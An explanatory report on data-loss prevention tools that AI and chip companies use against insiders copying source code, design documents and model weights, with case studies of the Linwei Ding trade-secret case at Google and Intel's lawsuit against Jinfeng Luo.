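# Data-loss prevention against insiders who copy AI source code, design documents and model weights

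## How data-loss prevention works and what an AI company asks it to protect

Data-loss prevention (DLP) is software that detects, logs or blocks confidential data leaving an organisation's control. Companies run it on work computers, on the network and in cloud accounts such as email and file storage. Most of the technology was developed to protect personal and financial records. Microsoft, for example, lists credit card numbers, health records, Social Security numbers and "proprietary data" among the things its DLP product, Purview, protects.

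AI companies use the same tools against insiders, who are employees or contractors with authorised access to the company's systems. The companies fear exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data to a place they do not control. Insiders already have a password, a company laptop and often a good reason to open the file, so exfiltration looks much like routine copying. Vendors do not promise to stop a determined thief. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* describes the product's purpose as monitoring sensitive items and helping to prevent their "unintentional sharing".

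### Design documents, source code and model weights

Design documents describe how a chip, a model or a training run works. They consist of text, slides and diagrams, and hundreds of colleagues may have a reason to read them. Software can detect copied text well by comparing a suspect passage with the original. Diagrams are harder to detect, because a tool that searches text finds none in a drawing unless it first runs text recognition. Wide sharing also makes theft harder to spot, since one more download is weak evidence of it when half a department opens the document every week.

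Source code is text too, but it comes in many small files that engineers move every day. They copy repositories to laptops, send changes back, and paste functions into messages to colleagues. Much of the code is not secret, because a company's repositories usually contain open-source libraries and standard licence notices that are also on many other computers. A detector that cannot distinguish these from the company's own work will constantly raise false alarms.

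Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes. The file contains no words to search for, but it normally stays on servers, and few employees have an everyday need to move it elsewhere. A company's best clues to the theft of weights are therefore size and location, though these are poor clues to the theft of a ten-page document.

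### Where the tools sit

An endpoint agent is a program on a work computer that records or blocks actions such as copying, uploading and attaching drives. Microsoft's agent can audit or restrict copying to the clipboard, a USB drive or a network share, as well as printing, browser uploads and Bluetooth transfers. When someone copies a file to a USB drive, the log entry includes the file's name and any previous name, its size and path, a hash of its contents, the user, the program that made the copy, and the drive's manufacturer, model and serial number. An investigator can use that entry to link the file to the drive months later, even if the agent didn't block the copy. On Windows, the agent keeps enforcing its rules while the laptop is offline, but the security team sees the events only after the laptop reconnects.

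The agent's coverage has gaps, some of them in areas that matter most to an AI company. Microsoft's list of file types that can be monitored through policy includes C, C++, C# and Java, but not Python, the main language of AI research, or the common formats for weights. Archives such as ZIP files are on the list for Windows but not the one for macOS. Microsoft supports the agent on Windows, macOS and two versions of Windows Server, but the clusters that train large models mostly run Linux. Administrators can also exclude folders, and the agent neither audits nor restricts the files in them, so the exclusion list needs as much care as the rules.

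A blunter rule, which doesn't read file contents, covers some of the missing formats. Microsoft's *Help protect against sharing of a defined set of unsupported files* describes how to use it to restrict uploads, USB copies, network-share copies and printing for chosen file extensions. A company could apply it to the extensions its weights use. Microsoft's *Endpoint Data Loss Prevention now supports a pre‑curated file extension list* (2026) says that, starting in mid-December 2026, the file-extension condition in ordinary rules will accept only types that the agent can scan. Existing policies will keep working until someone edits them.

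Network inspection examines traffic as it leaves the company network, usually at a proxy that decrypts it. In Microsoft's version, the proxy decrypts each secure web request, runs its checks, then re-encrypts and forwards the request unless a check has blocked it. To make this possible, the company signs the proxy's certificate with its own certificate authority. Microsoft says this inspection covers traffic from browsers, applications, add-ins and programming interfaces, but the endpoint agent's list of allowed and blocked upload sites works only in Edge, or in Chrome and Firefox with a Microsoft extension.

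The proxy also has limits. According to Microsoft's guide *Create content policies for network content filtering* (2026), the feature supports only HTTP/1.1, an older version of the web's transfer protocol, and not the newer QUIC protocol. A firewall rule that blocks QUIC makes most sites fall back to another kind of connection. The proxy detects ZIP files but does not unpack them. Blocking by file type is finished, but scanning for labels or sensitive content was still in preview in mid-2026. Files copied to a USB drive or sent to a local printer never cross the proxy, so only the endpoint agent can record them.

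Cloud account controls work inside the services where staff store and share files. Microsoft applies DLP policies to email, SharePoint and OneDrive storage, Teams messages and some other companies' cloud services. These controls can stop people outside the organisation from opening a shared file. They can also find confidential files stored before the rule existed, though for email they scan only new messages. They matter most for design documents, which staff keep in shared folders. Once an employee downloads a document to a laptop, the cloud service has a record of the download but cannot track what happens to the copy.

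### Logging, warning and blocking

The company chooses what the tool does when it finds a match. For devices, Microsoft offers three settings: "audit only", which records the action and lets it proceed; "block with override", which stops the action but lets the employee continue after giving a reason; and "block". The employee can pick the reason from a menu, where one default option is "My manager has approved this action". The warning is probably enough to stop someone who has attached the wrong file. Someone who means to take the file can click through it, but doing so leaves a false statement in the log that is useful as evidence later.

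Logging an event also does not always trigger an alert. In one of Microsoft's worked examples, a company blocks uploads of sensitive files to a list of websites. If an employee uploads such a file to a site that is not on the list, the upload succeeds and the agent records an audit event but sends no alert, so the company has evidence of the upload without knowing it. Microsoft keeps DLP alerts for 30 days in one console and six months in another, and an inquiry into a former employee may begin after they have expired.

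Blocking everything that looks confidential would keep employees from doing their jobs. Microsoft advises customers to start a new policy in simulation mode, in which the tool reports matches without acting on them, and to tune the rules before turning on any block. This tuning is hard when engineers move code all day, because even a low false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events that a tool wrongly flags) produces many alerts from thousands of harmless events.

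### Labels, patterns and whole-file hashes

The quickest way for a tool to recognise a confidential file is to check its origin information, which is data attached to the file that shows where it came from, such as its author, folder or confidentiality label. A tool can check a label without understanding the contents, so the check works equally well on diagrams and text. It fails when someone copies the contents without the label. For example, if an employee pastes a paragraph into a web page, Microsoft's agent evaluates only the pasted text, regardless of the source file's classification. To address this, the agent can block or log copying from a protected file to the clipboard.

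Keyword and pattern searches work on files that nobody has labeled. The tool looks for particular words, such as a project's code name, or for strings that match a regular expression, which describes text of a given format. Microsoft's tool also runs validation functions and looks for supporting evidence near the main match. These methods work well for credit card numbers, which have a standard length and a check digit. An unpublished training method has no standard format, and searching for a code name finds only the documents that use it. Cisco, which sells both pattern matching and comparison with a company's actual documents, argues that comparison produces fewer trivial alerts because patterns match anything that resembles sensitive data.

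The simplest such comparison uses a hash of the whole file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes that number. The company stores the hashes of its secret files, and the tool checks the hash of each outgoing file against them. Fortinet's *DLP fingerprinting* describes a network gateway that computes a hash for every file it detects in traffic, whatever its type. According to Broadcom's *What is the difference between 100% match and 'matched exactly'*, Symantec DLP counts a file as an exact match only if the hash, length and file format all agree.

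For files without text, exact matching is often the only comparison available. Skyhigh Security's *About Enhanced Index Document Matching (IDM) Fingerprints* explains that the company's product cannot extract text from such files, so it matches them exactly or not at all. According to Broadcom's *How DLP handles large files using IDM*, when Symantec's product cannot parse a file of more than 30 megabytes, it applies its usual matching to the first 30 megabytes and exact matching to the rest. Model weights would fall into that category. A company that saves a snapshot of its model every few hours during training would need a new hash for each snapshot, since each one differs from the last.

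### Content fingerprints

Documents and code change constantly, and people tend to copy only parts of them. A tool can still recognise copied text in another file by using a content fingerprint, which is a set of hashes computed from passages of the original document. The standard public method comes from *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003), which presents an algorithm with the following guarantee:

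1. Remove whatever should not affect the comparison. In prose this means spaces, punctuation and capital letters. For code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes removing comments as well, and a tool can also replace every variable name with the same letter, so that renaming variables makes no difference.
2. Take every run of k consecutive characters, each run starting one character after the last, and hash each run. A text of n characters gives n − k + 1 hashes.
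3. Slide a window across w consecutive hashes, one step at a time, and keep the smallest hash in each window. If two are equally small, keep the one further right.
4. Store the kept hashes in an index, with a note of the document and position each came from. When another file turns up, process it in the same way and look its hashes up.

Schleimer and colleagues illustrate the steps on a line from a pop song, "A do run run run, a do run run", which has 21 characters without spaces and punctuation. Setting k = 5 gives 17 hashes, and setting w = 4 gives 14 windows. The algorithm keeps only five hashes, because neighbouring windows overlap and usually have the same minimum hash.

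The guarantee is that the algorithm will find any shared passage of at least

**w + k − 1 characters.**

This is true because a passage of that length contains exactly w runs of k characters, whose hashes fill one window. If two documents contain the same passage, they share that window and its smallest hash, so the algorithm keeps that hash for both. The choice depends only on the hashes in the window, so the passage's position and the surrounding text don't affect it.

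With runs of k = 50 characters and windows of w = 51 runs, a match is guaranteed for any shared passage of at least 51 + 50 − 1 = 100 characters. A 100-character passage contains 100 − 50 + 1 = 51 runs, which fill one window. A shared passage of 50 to 99 characters may produce a match, depending on where the smallest hashes fall. The method is designed to ignore shorter passages, because short phrases often recur by chance. The count excludes spaces, so 100 characters is a few lines of code or a longish sentence.

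The company has to store every hash the algorithm keeps. On random data, that is a share of 2/(w + 1) of all hashes, which for w = 51 is about 3.8 per cent, or some 38,000 hashes for a million characters of text. To catch passages of 60 characters with the same k, a company would have to set w = 11 and keep one hash in six. Schleimer and colleagues tested the formula on 500,000 web pages with k = 50 and w = 100, a setting that guarantees detection of shared passages of at least 149 characters. The algorithm kept 1.986 per cent of the hashes, compared with a predicted 1.980 per cent.

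They also compared winnowing with an older, simpler method, which keeps every hash divisible by some fixed number. With the same amount of storage, the older method has about a 13.5 per cent chance of missing a given passage of the length that winnowing is guaranteed to detect. On the real web pages, it left one stretch of nearly 30,000 characters without a fingerprint. Keeping every fiftieth hash is even simpler, but it fails completely once somebody inserts a character at the start of the file, because all the positions shift.

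Winnowing can still match a copy after small edits. Changing one character affects at most the 50 runs that contain it, and text further away still matches. Shuffling paragraphs does not hide a copy either. But if someone thoroughly rewrites a document in their own words, no long run stays intact, and the company has to rely on its record of who opened the original.

Schleimer and colleagues report good experience with MOSS, a service that uses the algorithm to find plagiarism in programming homework. After MOSS had run for years, they knew of no false match caused by two different passages having the same hash, and they traced every missed match they saw to a software bug or a user's misunderstanding. This is the designers' own account, and homework is an easier setting than a company's network. In a DLP system, a genuine match can still be a false alarm, for instance when the shared passage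 is an open-source licence. The paper's remedy is to fingerprint the standard text separately and discard anything that matches it.

*FindMyText* (2026) still uses the method, with words in place of characters, to search very large collections of web text, and relies on the same guarantee. Commercial DLP products have comparable settings, but their thresholds are usually coarser than the 100-character example. Symantec's product needs at least 300 characters after clean-up for a partial match, according to Broadcom's *Data Loss Prevention IDM policy not doing partial matches*. Broadcom's *IDM incidents are created on whitelisted text* describes a minimum passage size, which administrators can lower, and a file of standard text for the product to ignore.

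Most products weaken the guarantee by reporting a match only when the overlap reaches a set percentage, which is 20, 60 or 80 for Cisco and anything from 10 to 90 for Broadcom. A paragraph from a long design document can share several fingerprints with the original and still fall short of that percentage. The clipboard rule on the source file catches some of these copies. Setting the percentage low catches more, but with the tradeoff Microsoft describes for its own product, where low confidence levels give the fewest misses and the most false alarms.

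How well this fits source code depends on the product. Cisco lists source code repositories as a use, and its indexing program can run in the background and re-index at regular intervals, which is necessary for code that changes daily. It allows one gigabyte of indexed text for the whole organisation. Microsoft designed its version for standard forms, such as a patent template that employees fill in. A customer can create about 100 fingerprints, and the feature does not detect matches in files larger than 4 megabytes or in password-protected files. Microsoft recommends choosing a small number of high-value documents. The feature is therefore adequate for a few important design documents but not for a repository of ten thousand source files.

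### Trained classifiers, volume and destination

Fingerprinting works only if somebody has already indexed the document, but a trained classifier can recognise documents that nobody has indexed. The company or the vendor trains it on examples of a category, such as engineering specifications, and it then estimates whether a new file belongs to that category. Some classifiers recognise programming languages. Classifiers are less precise than fingerprints because they detect resemblance, and an engineer's public conference paper may closely resemble a secret design document. Microsoft's trained classifiers can check files on devices, but they run in the cloud and support only Office and PDF files, with a limit of 64 megabytes for text. They do not work on text pasted into a browser. If a laptop uses up its daily data allowance for these checks, scanning continues on the device without them.

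The remaining signals do not depend on content. A tool can compare the amount an employee copies with what that employee or their colleagues usually copy, and it can treat a personal storage account differently from a supplier's website. *Create content policies for network content filtering* describes how a company can write rules for categories of website and take the user's current risk level into account. Sending a whole source-code repository to an unfamiliar address is suspicious whatever the files contain. Model weights are so large that a company can base a control on volume alone. This control, called an egress limit, caps how much data can leave a protected system, or how fast. A single design document is too small for volume to be useful, so the tool has to rely on the destination alone.

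### Which signals survive a change to the file

Files often change for innocent reasons on their way out of a company. People paste text into an email, export slides as a PDF or zip a folder to save space. Microsoft warns that even a new footer or an upgrade to a newer file format can prevent a 100 per cent match. A tool can't read the contents of compressed files unless it opens the archive. Microsoft lists ZIP, RAR, 7z and TAR archives among the files its Windows agent scans for content, but its network proxy, as described above, does not open ZIP files.

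Converting a document to an image removes its text, but optical character recognition, software that reads the letters in a picture, can recover it. Microsoft sells this as an option at $1 per 1,000 images and counts every page of a scanned PDF as an image. Once a company turns it on, keyword rules, classifiers and fingerprints also apply to pictures. On laptops it handles images of up to 50 megabytes, and it stops for the day after a device has sent 1,024 megabytes for scanning, unless an administrator raises the limit. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an extension, off by default, that covers pictures embedded in Office documents and PDFs, where many design diagrams are.

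The table below covers what a tool can still recognise in the changed copy. It leaves out any log entry an endpoint agent may have made when the employee opened, copied or renamed the original.

| Signal | Pasting into another file or a web page | Change of format | Compression | Conversion to an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label or other origin information | No | Only if the converting program carries it over | Only if the tool opens the archive | Usually not |
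| Keywords and patterns | Yes, if the pasted part contains them | Yes, if the tool can extract the text | Only if the tool opens the archive | Only with text recognition |
| Whole-file hash | No | No | Only if the tool opens the archive and hashes the files inside | No |
| Content fingerprint | Yes, above the minimum length and percentage | Yes for text; no for weights | Only if the tool opens the archive | Only with text recognition |
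| Trained classifier | In a new file, if enough text remains; not in Microsoft's browser paste check | Yes, if the product supports the new format | Only if the tool opens the archive | Only with text recognition |
| Unusual volume | Rarely, since pasted text is small | Yes, though the size may change | Partly, since the archive is smaller | Partly, since the size changes |
| Unusual destination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

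## Google: chip design documents copied through a notes app, 2022–2023

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied internal documents about the company's AI hardware into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF and uploaded them to a personal Google account. The first upload was on 21 May 2022. Google discovered the uploads around 29 December 2023, nineteen months later, after someone outside the company told it about a talk Ding had given to investors in Beijing.

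The documents described the AI chips Google designs, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and the machines it builds around graphics processors (GPUs) bought from another company. They also covered a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges concerned specifications and design documents, and did not mention model weights.

The fullest public accounts are the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) and The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), by a reporter who attended the trial. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets, and the judge has upheld that part of the verdict. Ding is appealing, but the conviction leaves little doubt that he copied the documents. Some surrounding details remain the prosecutors' allegations.

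### The controls Google had

Prosecutors described Google's controls at length, because US law protects a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. One control was a DLP system that "monitored and logged certain data transfers" to and from Google's network. Google also logged employees' activity on the network, including file transfers to Google Drive and Dropbox. Prosecutors did not describe the DLP system as blocking transfers, and there is no public evidence that any Google control stopped one of Ding's uploads.

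Google required each device to identify and authenticate itself before it could reach the corporate network, and required two-factor authentication for employees' work accounts. These checks are good at keeping strangers out, but they did not stop Ding, who had a Google laptop and his own login.

Google also had an "Impossible Location Signal", which alerted the security team if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from an internet (IP) address registered somewhere else. The company collected the times and places of badge scans and the IP addresses from which employees logged in, and automated tools and human analysts regularly reviewed the combined data. Google told employees to report remote work from abroad, and it automatically limited the network access of anyone travelling to certain countries, including China.

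Fewer employees had access to the documents than to the network. According to the prosecutors, Google restricted the trade secrets in the case to employees whose duties related to them. Ding, who worked on software that helps GPUs run AI programs efficiently, was one of those employees. His job entitled him to read about the hardware, the software platform and the models they supported. He had signed an employment agreement that forbade him to keep confidential documents after leaving or to take on competing work.

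### From the intranet to a personal account

Ding took notes from his first day at Google, according to The Wire China. His notes app held a summary of a self-help book, advice to himself on "soft skills", and records of his work on chips and networking. To save material from Moma, Google's confidential intranet, he pasted the text or a screenshot into a note. Plenty of engineers probably do something similar. The material was still on a Google laptop, so nothing had been exfiltrated yet. An endpoint agent could have logged or blocked the copying, but a rule strict enough to stop it would have interrupted a lot of ordinary work.

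In May 2022 Ding had a video call with the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a Chinese startup looking for a chief technology officer. On 21 May he converted 129 files from the notes app into PDFs and uploaded them to a Google Drive folder in his personal account. He did the same in June and July. Over the three months he uploaded nearly 600 documents, including 55 that the government later alleged were trade secrets.

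According to the prosecution's opening statement, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), a second batch of trade-secret documents followed in 2023, around the time Ding was founding his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. The indictment gives 2 May 2023 as the date of the last upload to this account. In closing, the prosecution argued that Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail. Google could not have noticed that pattern at the time because it did not know about the investors.

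Google's logs recorded the names of the uploaded files and showed that they had gone to a personal account. Nobody acted on these entries at the time, but investigators later used them to reconstruct the copying. The work laptop's logs also recorded Ding uploading a video to his personal account on 19 August 2023. He made it viewable to anyone with the link, and three days later the logs showed an executive at MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator, opening it. Prosecutors alleged that in the video Ding explained technology Google had built and presented it as his own product. A DLP tool that searches documents for text would have found little to match in a video, but the upload was logged regardless of what the file contained.

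### How much he took

Published figures for the theft range from 105 documents to 14,000 files, mostly because they are counts of different things at different stages of the case. The numbers in the table come from the US Department of Justice's original *Indictment* (2024), the superseding indictment, the department's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial coverage and a report of a later hearing, Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

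| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Unique files with confidential information in the first personal account, as charged in March 2024 | US Department of Justice |
| More than 1,000 files | The same account, as charged in February 2025 | US Department of Justice |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything the government said he transferred between spring 2022 and spring 2023 | Courthouse News |
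| 4,374 screenshots | Images included in those PDFs | The Wire China |
| 105 documents | The documents that the government said contained trade secrets | Courthouse News |
| 2,425 pages | The pages that the government said contained trade secrets | The Wire China |
| More than 2,000 pages | Apparently the same pages, rounded down | US Department of Justice |
| 66 files | A separate upload to a second personal account in December 2023 | The Wire China |

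The two indictments give minimum figures. Prosecutors filed the first only two months after the FBI obtained the contents of Ding's accounts, so the count probably grew as they worked through the files. Bloomberg Government reported 14,000 "files" from the opening statement, which is almost certainly a mistake for 14,000 pages.

By these numbers, the alleged trade secrets were about 8 per cent of the documents and 17 per cent of the pages. They averaged 23 pages each, compared with 11 for the whole collection. Most of what Ding uploaded was therefore not charged as a trade secret, although prosecutors described more than 1,000 of the files as confidential.

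### What pasting removed

Google had a monitoring tool, WebProtect, that was supposed to flag suspicious activity. Matt Linton, a member of the Google security team that investigated Ding, testified that Ding's copying and pasting had the effect of "stripping away contextual information that WebProtect would rely on to flag activity". His examples were Google's identifiers for a document's authors and the internal folder it came from. Eslinger (2026), in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*, reported similar testimony from a Google security manager on 13 January 2026.

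Pasting text elsewhere does not carry over information about its origin. The PDFs Ding made from his notes were new files that did not record the original authors or folders, even where the words were identical. His screenshots also lacked this information.

Prosecutors told the jury that Ding used this route to bypass Google's monitoring. His lawyers said the files were personal notes meant to help him retain knowledge of his work. Who was right matters little for detection, because bypassing WebProtect took no special skill. An engineer who had never heard of the tool and simply liked taking notes would have removed the same information.

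Google's security officials also pointed to the volume of data. A system called Santa records about three trillion data points on employee activity a day. Another program logs the files that employees upload and download on company devices, at a rate of six million events a day. At that rate, the 129 files uploaded on 21 May 2022 would have been about one event in every 46,000. This volume helps explain why nobody came across the uploads by chance, but it is a weaker explanation for why automated rules did not catch them, since such rules can check every event for particular features.

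### Which signals were left

The PDFs had lost two of the signals in the previous section's table, origin information and the hash of the original file, by the time they left the laptop.

Content fingerprints could have detected the pasted text. A PDF made from a note normally keeps typed text as text, and a passage copied word for word would produce the same fingerprints as the original. Google would have needed to index the intranet pages beforehand and set the matching threshold low enough to catch a note that combined short extracts from several pages. A classifier trained on chip specifications might also have recognised some of the text without an index.

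The 4,374 screenshots are a harder problem. There was roughly one for every three pages, so a tool that could not read text in images would have missed a large part of the collection. With text recognition, the tool could have searched the screenshots for code names and compared longer passages with an index. It could also have found a confidentiality notice if Ding's screenshot included one. A chip diagram with a few short labels would have contained very little text to match.

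The file names were a better clue. In December 2023, investigators found in the logs that many of the uploaded files had names matching internal code names for Google's most advanced AI chips. Pasting and screenshots would not have gotten around a rule that flags those names, because a tool can check a file name without opening the file. On its own, the rule would flag many harmless files, since engineers who work on a chip use its code name all day. Restricting it to uploads to personal accounts would remove most of those.

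The destination also stayed the same through every change Ding made. Google's staff use Google Drive for work, so a rule based on the web address alone would not have been enough, and the software had to distinguish personal accounts from company ones. Google could evidently do this by December 2023, when it detected an upload to another of Ding's personal accounts.

Monitoring upload volume would have helped only if Google counted files, because the amount of data was small. Even at a megabyte per screenshot, all 4,374 would total less than five gigabytes over a year, too little to reach an egress limit designed for model weights. Six million events a day average fewer than 40 for each of the more than 160,000 employees the defence mentioned at trial, so 129 uploads in one day was high, but not extraordinary for someone backing up a folder.

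The public record doesn't show which of these signals Google was using in 2022. Linton's testimony, as reported, explains what WebProtect lost, but not whether the software also compared text, read images or checked file names. It is also unclear whether WebProtect raised no alert or raised one that nobody followed up. The indictment states only that Ding's method helped him "evade immediate detection". The number of charged documents, out of 105, that were mainly screenshots is also unknown, so it is hard to judge how much text recognition could have helped with the most important material.

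### The upload Google caught

On 2 December 2023, while in China seeking investment in Zhisuan, Ding uploaded 66 more files from Google's network to a second personal Drive account. Google detected the upload within days. Some files contained information about Google employees, which made the security team suspect that he was planning to take a new job and recruit colleagues. News reports do not explain what triggered the detection. These files may have kept the origin information that the earlier ones had lost, or the employee data may have matched a rule that the chip documents did not.

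Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, interviewed Ding by video on 8 December. Ding told him that he did not have another job and was not looking for one. According to the indictment, he said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work at Google. Fuller had him sign a "self-deletion affidavit" stating that he had searched his devices and accounts and "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies" of Google's non-public information. Fuller then closed the case.

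By that time, more than 14,000 pages were in Ding's other personal account. Google still had the logs of those uploads, and it found the uploads when it searched his network history three weeks later. A search on 8 December would presumably have found them too. The investigator already had a name, a laptop and a confirmed upload to a personal account, so the scale of Google's monitoring does not explain why nobody looked further back before closing the case. The public record does not show the reason.

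Google also had no technical check on the affidavit. It could delete files from its own laptop, but it relied on Ding's word for what was in his personal accounts. The US Department of Justice says Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets from his cloud account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. That means he did so at least four days after signing the affidavit. None of the controls listed in the indictment covered a transfer between a personal account and a personal machine. Google's record of how the files reached that account was the most useful thing it still had once they were there.

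### A badge in California and a laptop in China

Ding had given his employee badge to an intern and asked her to scan it from time to time so that he would appear to be in the office. She did so on 4, 6 and 8 December, while he was in China. The Wire China reported that Google should have been able to tell from the laptop's IP address that he was there, but it failed to flag the mismatch. Google learned about the badge from surveillance footage around 29 December.

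Prosecutors said Google had built the Impossible Location Signal for cases where an employee's badge was scanned in one country and their account was logged in from another. The 8 December scan took place on the day of the interview. Fuller testified that Ding appeared on the call in a very dark room, slightly dishevelled and putting on his glasses, and did not seem to be in the office. It was 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China. Comparing that day's badge record with the laptop's address would have given Fuller good reason to doubt the rest of Ding's answers.

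Nobody has publicly explained why the signal failed. The intern testified that employees fairly commonly scanned each other's badges after Google began requiring office attendance again in 2023. If so, the system may have flagged many mismatches for people who were simply at home, and analysts may have come to discount them, though this is a guess.

Google's automatic limits on employees travelling to China did not prevent the 2 December upload. The indictment does not state whether Ding had reported this trip, or whether the limits applied only to trips that employees reported. He had also spent almost five months in China between October 2022 and March 2023, in the middle of the period the charges cover. The published accounts don't establish whether he uploaded anything to the first account while he was there.

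### The tip and the search of the logs

Ding resigned by email on 26 December, after returning to California. He had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. On 28 December, Google's logs recorded him trying to open many internal documents on Moma, including some he did not have permission to view, which the access restrictions blocked. Although he had just resigned, this burst of activity did not trigger the response that followed.

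That night somebody outside Google, whose identity is not public, told the company about Ding's presentation at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing in November. Ding had told investors there that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world able to build computing platforms of Google's size, and on one slide he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Google suspended his access to the intranet within an hour of the tip.

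After the suspension, he could still use the files on the laptop. At 7.30 the next morning he entered the Sunnyvale campus with a guest badge and repeatedly tried and failed to log in to the network. About half an hour later he deleted the PDFs in bulk, emptied the trash folder and deleted Voicemod, a voice-changing program. Prosecutors said he had downloaded Voicemod the day before a scheduled call in which MiraclePlus expected to hear a reference from a Google vice-president. Google locked the laptop remotely about half an hour after the deletions. An immediate lock might have preserved the files, but the deletions did little to hide the theft, because the laptop's activity logs recorded them and the uploaded copies were still in his account.

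Google's investigators then searched Ding's network history and found the uploads from May 2022 to May 2023. They could do this because the company had kept its logs for at least nineteen months, longer than the six months Microsoft keeps DLP alerts. Google collected Ding's laptop and phone on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents searched his home on 6 January, a day before his flight. A week later they obtained the contents of the two personal accounts and confirmed that the files were there.

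Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific" in an interview with The Wire China. That criticism seems fair for December 2023, when Google had caught an upload and had the logs to investigate it, but accepted a signed promise instead. The failures of 2022 are harder to judge without knowing what WebProtect could do or how many other employees were uploading files to personal accounts.

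### The argument over labels and access

Ding's lawyers used the weaknesses in Google's controls to argue that the documents were not trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) summarizes their closing argument that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that some of the information had already appeared in patents. "They weren't labeling things correctly," Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury. In the opening statement, his colleague Lora Krsulich had cited a cartoon that Google had marked "Confidential" as an example.

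If the defence was right about the labels, a DLP tool that relied on them would have missed an unlabelled chip document even if Ding had uploaded the original, and it would have raised an alert about the cartoon. If access was as broad as the defence described, the opening of a document would also have been almost useless as a warning sign.

The prosecution responded by pointing to Google's other protections for the material. The indictment lists guards, badges, network monitoring, confidentiality agreements, training, and limits on access to staff whose jobs were relevant. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the figure of 160,000 unless access varied widely between documents, which is possible because the defence spoke of "many" of them, not all. Before the trial, the judge allowed James Pooley, an intellectual-property expert, to testify about best practices and the tradeoffs companies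 face in protecting trade secrets, but excluded the rest of his proposed evidence, according to MLex's *US partially wins bid to bar IP expert testimony* (2025).

Prosecutors also relied on the documents' value. Their expert witnesses testified that the material would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years to develop. Steve Novak, a defence expert, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate the system from the 105 documents. The government offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone else or opened the notes after uploading them.

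An exchange shown at the trial suggests that Ding did not need a label to know the documents were confidential. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman messaged him on WeChat, asked him to tell the company's software group about Moma, and asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding replied that the documents were subject to confidentiality requirements, but that what a person knew was no longer covered after they left the job. By then he had uploaded nearly 600 documents.

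### The verdict and the appeals

The jury took about three hours to find Ding guilty on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Jurors said afterwards that they based their decision on the kind of information he took and how he acquired it, according to *US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken* (Miller, 2026), so the copying method that had bypassed WebProtect counted against him.

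On 20 August 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The dates of the uploads mattered because most of the evidence about Chinese state bodies came from late 2023, months after the files had left Google. At an earlier hearing, Chhabria had doubted that the December download could count as a new theft, since Ding was only moving files he had already stolen.

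On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit, citing the broadcaster KQED, reported a fine of $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported one of $2,500.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts restored, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October 2026, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus.

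## Intel: one transfer blocked and the next completed, 2025

Intel accuses a former software engineer, Jinfeng Luo, of copying nearly 18,000 files to his own storage device during his last four days at the company in July 2025. Less than a week earlier, Intel's software had stopped him from copying one file to an external hard drive. Intel noticed the alleged copying soon after it happened, whereas Google took nineteen months to find Ding's first uploads. But by the time Intel noticed, the files were on a device outside its control.

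The allegations are unproven. They come from Intel's court complaint, which Security Boulevard's *Intel Sues Ex-Employee It Claims Stole 18,000 Company Files* (2025) and ITPro's *Laid off Intel engineer accused of stealing 18,000 files on the way out* quote. Luo worked on electronic design automation tools, the software engineers use to design chips, according to Francke's *Ex-Intel Engineer Accused of Stealing Thousands of Confidential Files*. News reports describe the files mainly by their confidentiality markings, so it is unclear whether any concerned AI chips.

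### The allegations and the lawsuit

Luo joined Intel in September 2014. On 7 July 2025, during mass layoffs, Intel told him his job would end on 31 July. According to the complaint, he tried to copy a file from his work laptop to an external hard drive on 23 July, but Intel's internal controls blocked the transfer. On 28 July he allegedly connected a network-attached storage (NAS) device and, over four days, copied nearly 18,000 files to it from the laptop and his Intel accounts. Intel says many of them were "Intel Top Secret" or contained confidential information.

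Press accounts differ on some details. TechRadar's *An ex-Intel employee apparently stole thousands of secret files when he left* dates the notice to July 2024. That is almost certainly a mistake, since PC Gamer's *Intel is suing an ex-employee of 11 years* dates Intel's attempts to reach Luo after he left to August through October 2025. Francke gives the total as "over 18,000" files, but the complaint's wording, as quoted by Security Boulevard, is "nearly 18,000".

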